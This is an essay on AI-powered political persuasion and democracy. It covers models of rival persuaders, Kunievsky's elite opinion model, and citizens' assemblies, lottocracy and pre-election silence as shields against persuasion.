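The larger advantages in the table come from gaps that researchers have already measured. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of models, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would give Claude's side a 19% advantage, if the gap wasn't due to chance. The most persuasive spring 2025 version of GPT-4o was about a third stronger than a small, freely available Llama model trained to persuade. By Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, a party that relied on elite human debaters would face an AI opponent about 55% stronger, even before counting how many more voters the AI could talk with at once.

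Parties could probably narrow such gaps by renting the same commercial model. But campaigns with identical chatbots would still be unequal if one could pay to reach more voters, and at high values of *k* they would have to match each other's reach almost exactly to cancel out. A company could also keep its best model for itself or for a candidate it favored.

Companies also decide what their models will argue for. GPT-4o nearly always agreed to promote conspiracy theories, while GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused, and that refusal favored the truth. But if a company's model refused to argue for one side of an ordinary dispute about taxes or immigration, that side would have to use a weaker model. A company might call either kind of refusal a safety measure.

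### Kunievsky's model of rival elites

A party in office can also prepare public opinion for the next election, which the contest formula leaves out because it treats each election separately. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models political elites who can pay to change what the public supports and who plan for what they will need it to support later.

The model begins with one elite, which chooses between two policies in each period. Events determine which policy it wants. It needs the support of at least half the public to enact a policy. It can pay to shift public opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift. Suppose getting its way is worth 4 to the elite, and moving opinion costs 1 for 10 points, 4 for 20 points and 9 for 30 points.

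If 60% of the public oppose the policy an elite wants today, the elite spends only enough to bring opposition down to 50%, because more support would cost extra and gain it nothing. If events change and it wants the opposite policy, it can shift the majority back at almost no cost. Kunievsky proves that such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split. It may even benefit from weakening a majority that agrees with it, in case it wants a different policy later. Cheaper persuasion gets the public to an even split faster.

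Kunievsky calls this polarization, meaning only that the public splits into two equal halves, which need not dislike each other. Polls would show a closely divided country, and the elite would always get the policy it wanted.

Now suppose two elites take turns in office and always want opposite policies. A governs first and wants a policy that 60% of people support. If A leaves opinion alone, it gets its policy, worth 4. But when B takes over, it will cost B only 1 to bring support down to 50% and enact the opposite policy.

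A can instead spend 1 to raise support to 70%. Reversing that would cost B 4, which is all that winning is worth, so B doesn't try. If there is an 80% chance that A will still want the same policy next period, A can expect another 3.2 while it is out of office. After subtracting the 1 it spent on persuasion, A's total is 6.2 instead of 4. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks" because the rival could reverse them but won't find it worth the cost.

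Under these conditions, rival elites produce broad agreement where a single elite would have produced division. The agreement exists because one side made public opinion too hard for the other to change, but it could look like a healthy consensus to an outsider.

Cheaper persuasion makes a semi-lock harder to maintain. If moving opinion costs a quarter as much, A has to push support to 90% before B gives up. If it costs a twenty-fifth as much, B can profitably win back even a unanimous public, so A has no way to deter B. When Kunievsky simulates a long series of turns in office with cheap persuasion, opinion returns to an even split. Each elite gets its way when it governs, and policy can reverse each time power changes hands.

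The model assumes that the elites alternate in office whatever the public thinks, so it cannot show whether persuasion would let one of them stay in power. Only the elite in power changes opinion in any period, whereas real parties try to persuade voters at the same time. Voters in the model also have no reasons for their views that might make it harder to win support for one policy than the other. The model is still useful because it shows that two equally strong persuaders can change public opinion, producing a lopsided majority or an even split depending on what persuasion costs.

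### Equal chances, accurate beliefs and voters' judgment

People who hope that rival persuaders will cancel out may want equal chances for the parties, accurate beliefs among voters, or votes that reflect the voters' own judgment. Evenly matched persuaders help most with equal chances, because each party can then expect to win sometimes. A realist like Przeworski needs little more than this from an election.

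A balance between rival persuaders would not satisfy Christiano or others who worry about unequal power. Two parties with equal persuaders have equal power over each other, but the few people who instruct those persuaders still have far more influence than any ordinary voter.

#### Whether balance leads to the truth

Two equally persuasive rivals could leave voters as misinformed as one persuader would. Suppose a rail line will cost $100 million. One party's chatbot says $50 million, the other party's says $300 million, and a voter who trusts them equally settles on $175 million. The chatbots err in opposite directions, but there is no reason for their errors to be the same size.

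The contest formula also allows a more hopeful outcome. If both sides have the same AI and the truth is slightly easier to defend, the side with the truth has an advantage. With a 5% advantage, it would win 92% of contests at *k* = 50, so very powerful persuasion would make the truth more likely to win. This is the best version of the argument for competition, but it depends on whether the truth really is easier to defend.

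Costello and colleagues found a clear average advantage with GPT-4o only when they told it to use accurate claims. Competition may therefore work much better if rival persuaders have to be accurate, as they do in Gentzkow and Kamenica's theory. Even then, the benefit would be largest where one side is plainly wrong. Two parties arguing about a housing plan could both win votes with accurate facts, and neither would necessarily tell voters which facts matter most.

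#### Whether balance leaves the choice to voters

If every voter sided with the last chatbot she talked to, and the order were random, each party would get about half the votes and win about half the time. The contest would be fair to the parties, but the result would contain no information about what any voter thought of them.

Sniderman and Theriault's experiment is evidence that people can do better than this. Their participants used competing arguments to find the answer that suited their values, so voters who hear both sides might express their judgment better than voters who hear neither. But the participants heard two brief considerations together, and nobody knows whether people would do as well after two long conversations with systems that can each out-argue an expert. An experiment could test this by giving voters both conversations in different orders and checking whether their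 final choices depended on their values or on the order.

Giving both candidates equal chances can conflict with voters' judgment. If 65% of voters would prefer one candidate after hearing everything relevant, an election that reflects their judgment should almost always choose her. Giving her opponent a 50% chance would be unfair to her and to the voters who prefer her. Anyone who wants elections to reflect voters' judgment should therefore want persuaders to preserve this informed majority. Balanced persuaders do so only if the better-supported side keeps its advantage when both become stronger.

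### Views that no persuader defends

Competition between persuaders can inform voters about a choice only if somebody pays to argue for each option. Suppose a town is deciding what to do with a park. Before any campaigning, 40 of 100 voters would keep it, 30 would build homes on it and 30 would build offices. Two developers then fund equally persuasive chatbots, one arguing for homes and the other for offices. Each chatbot wins over ten of the voters who wanted to keep the park. Homes and offices now have 40 votes each and the park has 20, so the option that was most popular finishes last even though the two chatbots were evenly matched.

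The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described this problem in *The Semisovereign People* (1960): "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Cheap AI could help, since the park's supporters might be able to afford a chatbot when they could never have afforded a campaign office. They would still have to get people to talk with it, and the developers can pay for that more easily. Future residents, children and people who don't yet know that a decision will affect them are even less likely to have a chatbot arguing for them.

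Rival persuaders may also want to hide the same facts. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's theory, information comes out because the losing side gains by revealing it. If both parties take money from the same landlords' association, neither gains by telling tenants about the donations. The same is true if both parties want to keep new rivals off the ballot or have made promises they know the budget cannot cover. A third party might help, but only if it does not share those interests.

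Rival parties could also share an interest in staying on good terms with an AI company. If both parties' chatbots run on the same company's models, the company could favor one party by giving it a slightly better version. At *k* = 50, a 1% improvement would raise that party's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, and neither party could easily detect a difference that small. Both parties might therefore avoid debating whether to regulate the company, even if voters heard excellent arguments about every other issue in the campaign.

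## Citizens' assemblies and other bodies shielded from campaigning

If both parties would rather not discuss how to regulate the company behind their chatbots, randomly chosen citizens could take up the question. They would not be running in the next election, so they would not need the company's goodwill to win it. Choosing decision-makers by lot is called *sortition*, and a *minipublic* is a randomly selected group of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and give a recommendation or decision. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies worldwide.

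A member of a citizens' assembly with one vote in a hundred has good reason to spend several weekends on a housing bill, while one voter among millions has little reason to spend even an evening on it. A campaign can advertise to a whole electorate, but it can't easily target a hundred people whose names it doesn't know. Members also hear the opposing case from people who believe it, which many voters never do.

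### How a minipublic works

Suppose a city asks 100 residents to decide on the housing plan that lowered rents in eleven of the thirty cities that tried it.

1. **Stratified random selection.** The organizers write to 10,000 residents picked at random, and perhaps 400 agree to take part. A computer draws 100 of them so that the group matches the city in age, sex, income and neighborhood. A persuader cannot pack the assembly with supporters or start working on the members early, because nobody knows who they will be.
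2. **Balanced briefings.** People who disagree about the plan check a written summary of the case for and against it. Members start with the results from all thirty cities, so a chatbot that mentions only the successes is less likely to mislead them.
3. **Questioning of experts.** Members put their own questions to experts with opposing views. A persuader then finds it harder to win with a private argument that nobody has had the chance to answer.
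4. **Moderated small groups.** About a dozen members at a time discuss what they have heard, and a moderator makes sure everyone can speak. A member who has picked up a false claim has to repeat it in front of people who may know better.
5. **A vote.** A secret ballot reduces the pressure to go along with the group. It also means that anyone who bribes a member can't check how she voted.

### What a long weekend of deliberation did

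The American political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling*, a version of the citizens' assembly in which members fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after deliberating, instead of trying to reach a joint decision. Researchers can then see how each person's views changed.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a national test called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13, questioned panels of experts and could ask neutral fact-checkers to check claims. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions but did not deliberate.

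Among Republicans, support for taking in fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for protecting people who came to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats moved away from some of the most ambitious plans for redistributing income. The parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 most polarized proposals, but stayed about as far apart on the Green New Deal. The control group's views hardly changed.

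These effects are large. On refugees, the average Republican moved 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. That is equivalent to 23 points on the scale researchers use for chatbots, where a conversation with a leading AI moves people about 13. The comparison favors deliberation, because the shift on refugees was one of the biggest and a weekend is far longer than a chat. But whoever designs such a weekend evidently has a powerful way to change minds.

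Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned the participants again ten months later, during a bitter presidential campaign. Their policy views had moved most of the way back, with no clear lasting effect compared with the control group. Fishkin and his colleagues do not think this matters for a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. But it does mean that an assembly should decide before its members go back to an ordinary campaign.

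The participants' voting intentions are more puzzling. Just before the 2020 election, 60% of them intended to vote for Biden and 31% for Trump, compared with 45% and 41% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", because participants had followed the campaign more closely and learned more about politics. The control group was somewhat more conservative and less educated from the start, which probably explains part of the gap. But a statistical model that allowed for such differences still underestimated support for Biden among participants with moderate views.

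A Republican could reasonably ask whether the weekend was as balanced as its organizers believed. The shift doesn't show whether it was, since either learning or slanted materials could have changed people's minds.

### How much power to give people chosen by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislators altogether. His book *Lottocracy* (2024) proposes twenty legislatures, each with 450 members chosen by lot and a single subject such as health care or trade. He argues in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (2025) that wealthy donors dominate both American parties. On the Free Range Podcast, he also cited voters' ignorance and the poor quality of political information, both of which a superhuman persuader could exploit.

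Greene (2026), in a review of *Lottocracy*, notes that Guerrero puts a person's lifetime chance of serving at about 12%. He considers this more meaningful than a tiny chance of deciding an election. In a country the size of the United States, 9,000 national seats would give only a tiny fraction of adults a turn, so a 12% chance would also require many local bodies.

Greene's main objection is that lottocracy gives organized opposition no way to win power. Under elections, people who are angry with the government can vote it out or build a party, but they cannot campaign for seats filled by lottery. She thinks this could threaten a country's stability, and a realist who values elections because they remove rulers peacefully would share that worry. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* also warns that companies could promise randomly chosen legislators well-paid jobs, as they do elected ones. Guerrero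 proposes rules against this, but similar rules might work for elected politicians.

*Open Democracy* (2020), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, also puts assemblies chosen by lot at the center of lawmaking, but lets other citizens propose laws and demand referendums. *Politics without politicians* (2026) continues her argument for replacing career politicians with ordinary people who serve temporarily. According to Keen On's *Politics Without Politicians*, she calls the idea "jury duty on steroids" and is directing Connecticut's first state-level citizens' assembly. Mass movements could use the powers her design gives citizens, but every referendum also gives a persuader another electorate to influence.

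In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg wants to give people chosen by lot a much smaller job. He points out that a law on one subject affects many others, so randomly chosen legislators would need years of training to judge laws independently. During those years they would make political friends and start to think about careers. With shorter terms, they would depend on the staff who brief them, and powerful interests would make extraordinary efforts to capture that staff.

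Bagg proposes *citizen oversight juries*, which would meet for a few days or weeks to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials favored a company when they approved its merger. Service would be compulsory. Jurors would hear from an advocate for each side, as in a trial, so nobody could pass off a partisan case as neutral advice. He argues that random selection blocks three common ways of influencing officials. A company can't choose the jurors, can't offer to advance their political careers because they have none, and can't count on them to share the assumptions of the political class.

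A jury like this could have reviewed the government's decision on the merger in Hadshar's story about Apex AI. It would be less useful for setting tax rates, where there is no narrow question. It would also depend on evenly matched advocates. If one side's lawyers had a much better AI to write their arguments, the jurors would face the same problem that voters face with rival persuaders in an election.

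### How few members a persuader needs

Suppose an assembly of 100 favors the housing plan by 55 to 45. If six supporters change sides, the plan loses by 49 to 51. In the contest with human experts, AI won over nearly half of the people who opposed its position. At that rate, a persuader would need to talk with only about 13 of the 55 supporters. A company with a billion dollars at stake could spend months and large sums on those 13 people, without needing the mass audience that it takes to persuade a million voters.

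Members would also be unusually susceptible to persuasion, because assemblies are designed to reduce the inattention and party loyalty that partly protect ordinary voters. But members also hear other people respond to what a chatbot tells them, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much that would weaken a superhuman persuader's influence.

Even if nobody interferes, a small assembly can differ from the public by chance. The table is based on the assumptions that 55% of the public would support the plan after deliberating and that the assembly is a simple random sample.

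| Members | Margin of error (points) | Chance that a majority opposes the plan | Switches needed to reverse a 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 6 |
| 500 | 4 | 1% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 3 | under 0.1% | 51 |

Stratification makes the sample somewhat more accurate if the traits that organizers balance are related to people's views. But if 100 members reject the plan by 51 to 49, an outsider cannot tell whether a persuader swayed six of them or the random draw was unrepresentative. A larger assembly makes an unrepresentative draw less likely and means the persuader must win over more people, though still only about one member in twenty.

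### Ways past the shield

The people who carry out random selection can compromise it. In 2018 the polling company that recruited members for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly found that an employee had signed up seven replacement members through personal contacts. Nobody showed that this was an attempt to influence the assembly, but seven members switching sides could reverse a vote of 55 to 45.

Organizers also have to decide which traits to balance. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* compares this to choosing which features to put on a map. If homeowners are more likely than tenants to accept the invitation, an assembly on rents could match the city in age and sex but still have too many homeowners.

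Whoever writes a citizens' assembly's briefings has the most direct influence on it, because every member reads them. If thirty cities had tried a policy, the writer could include all the results but put the successes on the first page. The writer could also leave out a third option that neither side supports, and two opposing experts might not object to the omission if they share assumptions. An organizer who used AI to draft the briefings could pass on a slant without noticing it.

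Many assemblies meet on several weekends, and members go home in between, where they can use their own phones. A conscientious member might ask her usual AI assistant to explain something an expert said. If 30 of the plan's 55 supporters did this, and their assistants argued against the plan and persuaded one in five, six would switch. Unlike the participants in the eight-week experiment on basic income, assembly members would bring up the subject themselves and probably read the answer carefully.

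#### AI as moderator and note-taker

Assemblies are slow and expensive, which gives organizers a reason to use AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI summaries as a way to involve tens of thousands of people while keeping discussions small. By 2024, researchers had trained a language model to write statements that a group could agree on. Summerfield and colleagues report that participants preferred these statements to human-written ones, and that the process helped move participants to the same side of an argument. Such a system might also be able to steer a group toward a particular conclusion.

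If one AI system writes the summaries for all eight groups in an assembly, a slight bias would tilt the whole assembly in the same direction. Eight human note-takers may have different biases, and a member can complain to the others about a bad summary. Chwalisz and colleagues warn against handing transcripts to a model and presenting the result to members as what they said, which practitioners told them puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. They also advise against AI moderators that decide who speaks, but they welcome translation, live captions and draft summaries that a facilitator checks and the group revises.

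In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a much larger process, in which AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do. Online discussions with AI facilitators would then test the resulting draft, and citizens' assemblies and referendums around the world could later amend or replace it. She chose the companies' platforms because nothing else could reach so many people quickly.

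Landemore admits that the models are not neutral and that a few companies control them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that leading models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Using several models on the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but it would not help if they shared a bias. Someone worried about unequal power would see the companies as running a consultation about their own product. The later assemblies could correct the draft, but they would start from a text that the companies' models had written.

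AI companies already fund research on democracy, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticizes that research for concentrating on sortition and deliberation. Assemblies can still be a good idea, but this is a reason to keep their funding and software independent of the companies whose influence they are supposed to limit.

#### Lobbying members directly

Once members' names are public, a persuader can approach them or their friends. Bagg argues that bribes and threats against ordinary people are crude and fairly easy to police. Persuasion is harder to police because it is usually legal. A member might get a friendly message from someone who seems to be a neighbor, and they might talk for weeks before the housing plan comes up. Personalization added little in the chatbot experiments, but those experiments didn't include weeks of conversation with one person.

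### What the safeguards cost

The simplest protection is to bring members together for a few days, keep their names secret and take away their phones. That would stop most outside persuasion, but it would also exclude some people who care for children or cannot leave work. Without phones, members would have to trust the organizers more, because they could not check the briefings. Keeping names secret would also make it harder for journalists to find out whether a member has a financial interest in the result.

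Organizers could let each side write its own briefing, and they could publish everything the members see, including every instruction to an AI system. This makes slanted materials much easier to detect. But publication also gives campaigners time to prepare answers to the arguments that members find convincing, and letting each side write its own briefing leaves out any view that no organized side defends.

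A city could hold two assemblies on the same question, with different staff and software, and compare the results. This would roughly double the cost. Even without any bias, two assemblies of 100 members could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance, so the comparison would reveal only a large bias.

Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect against a persuader who wanted to push a plan through. In an assembly of 100, if 55 members favored the plan, the persuader would have to win over 12 more. But a persuader who wanted to keep the present law, such as a group of landlords, would have an easier job, because a plan with 70 supporters would fail if only four changed their minds.

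I think these drawbacks favor Bagg's approach for decisions that a rich company badly wants to influence. Organizers can reasonably ask jurors to give up their phones for three days, but not for three years.

### When the public votes on an assembly's proposal

Many governments let an assembly recommend a change and then ask the whole electorate to approve it. Campaigners who could not influence the assembly can then try to defeat its proposal.

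In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly of 160 randomly selected people to spend most of a year studying its voting system. The assembly voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, short of the 60% the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, this time with public money for campaigns on both sides, only 39% supported it. The campaign may have changed minds, but the government had also reworded the question, and four years had passed since the assembly met.

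Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters during the 2005 campaign. Many knew little about the proposed system, and learning that ordinary citizens had designed it made people more likely to support it. So the assembly influenced the public partly because people trusted it, even if they could not have explained its reasoning.

In Ireland, a citizens' assembly and a hard-fought referendum campaign produced similar majorities for liberalising abortion law. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's members voted to make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Voters also had some protection from online persuasion, because Facebook blocked referendum ads from abroad during the campaign and Google stopped all referendum ads.

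In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality. One, which 67.7% voted against, would have widened the constitution's definition of the family. The other, which 73.9% voted against, concerned care in the home. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's text only required the state to "strive" to support it. Nobody knows how voters would have responded to the assembly's version.

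### Whether citizens should defer to an assembly

A government could avoid the second campaign by making an assembly's decisions final. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that this would require everyone else to obey decisions they had no part in. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she calls such obedience "blind deference" when people have no reason to expect that those deciding for them share their interests, values and aims.

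Suppose an assembly votes 60 to 40 to allow gene editing of human embryos. Lafont argues that a citizen who hasn't studied the question can't tell whether the 60 or the 40 share her values. She can "blindly obey" the decision, Lafont writes, but she can't "blindly make" it her own. Even if she accepts that the majority is probably right, she doesn't know what else she would have to believe to agree with it.

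She objects to trusting an assembly's advice in a referendum for the same reason. She imagines a policy that wins 80% of the vote instead of 65% because people with no opinion followed the assembly, which makes the policy's opponents look like a tiny minority. Persuasion makes this problem worse, because if a fifth of voters do whatever the assembly recommends, a persuader who wins over six members also gains those voters' support.

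The political theorist Robert Goodin replied that deference isn't blind if people have good reasons for it. For example, someone might follow majorities because that will get her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont accepts that example, but rejects deferring to a majority merely because it is likely to be correct.

Her concession weakens her case against assemblies. If a sample mirrors the public and splits 60 to 40, a citizen with no other evidence of how they would have voted has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, which gives them some reason to follow it. They have less reason if they belong to a religious minority whose members mostly voted the other way, and none if a persuader has changed enough votes to create the majority.

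According to Lafont, Fishkin replies that a whole country rarely deliberates well, so assemblies are a second-best solution and need real power to avoid being mere talk. Lafont answers that citizens can't govern themselves by handing decisions to a few. She would use assemblies to inform people before a referendum, to challenge existing laws and to examine new problems early. Activists could then use the results to win over their fellow citizens.

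That answer relies on citizens being able to persuade one another. If a superhuman persuader dominated public debate, activists using an assembly's report might still fail to win over the public, and obeying the assembly could leave people with more control than voting would. With persuasion at its present strength, Lafont's objection is a good reason to keep the public's final say on important laws. It is a weaker objection to a jury that only decides whether officials broke a rule, since people already accept such decisions from courts.

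### Silence before an election

Many countries give voters a more limited protection by banning campaigning just before the vote. In France, the official campaign ends at midnight on the Friday before a Sunday election. Such bans are meant to give voters time to think and to prevent last-minute claims that nobody has time to answer.

A short campaign silence would do little to undo the effect of a conversation that had already happened. If GPT-4o's effect in the UK experiments faded at a steady rate over the following month, it lost about 3% a day, so two days of silence would remove only about 7% of it. The loss might be greater if persuasion fades fastest at first.

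Pre-election silence periods can also make false claims harder to rebut. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread online in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The country's 48-hour silence period made it harder for politicians and the media to respond. In 2024, Ireland's media regulator dropped its ban on broadcasters covering the election just before a vote, partly so that they could correct false claims.

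A law could require chatbots to refuse to recommend candidates during the silence while still explaining how to vote. The law would be easier to enforce against a few large companies than against a campaign running a small model on its own computers. It would also take away help when voters most want it. In the United States, it would probably face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court struck down an Alabama ban on election-day editorials in 1966, partly because the ban left people no time to answer charges made the day before.
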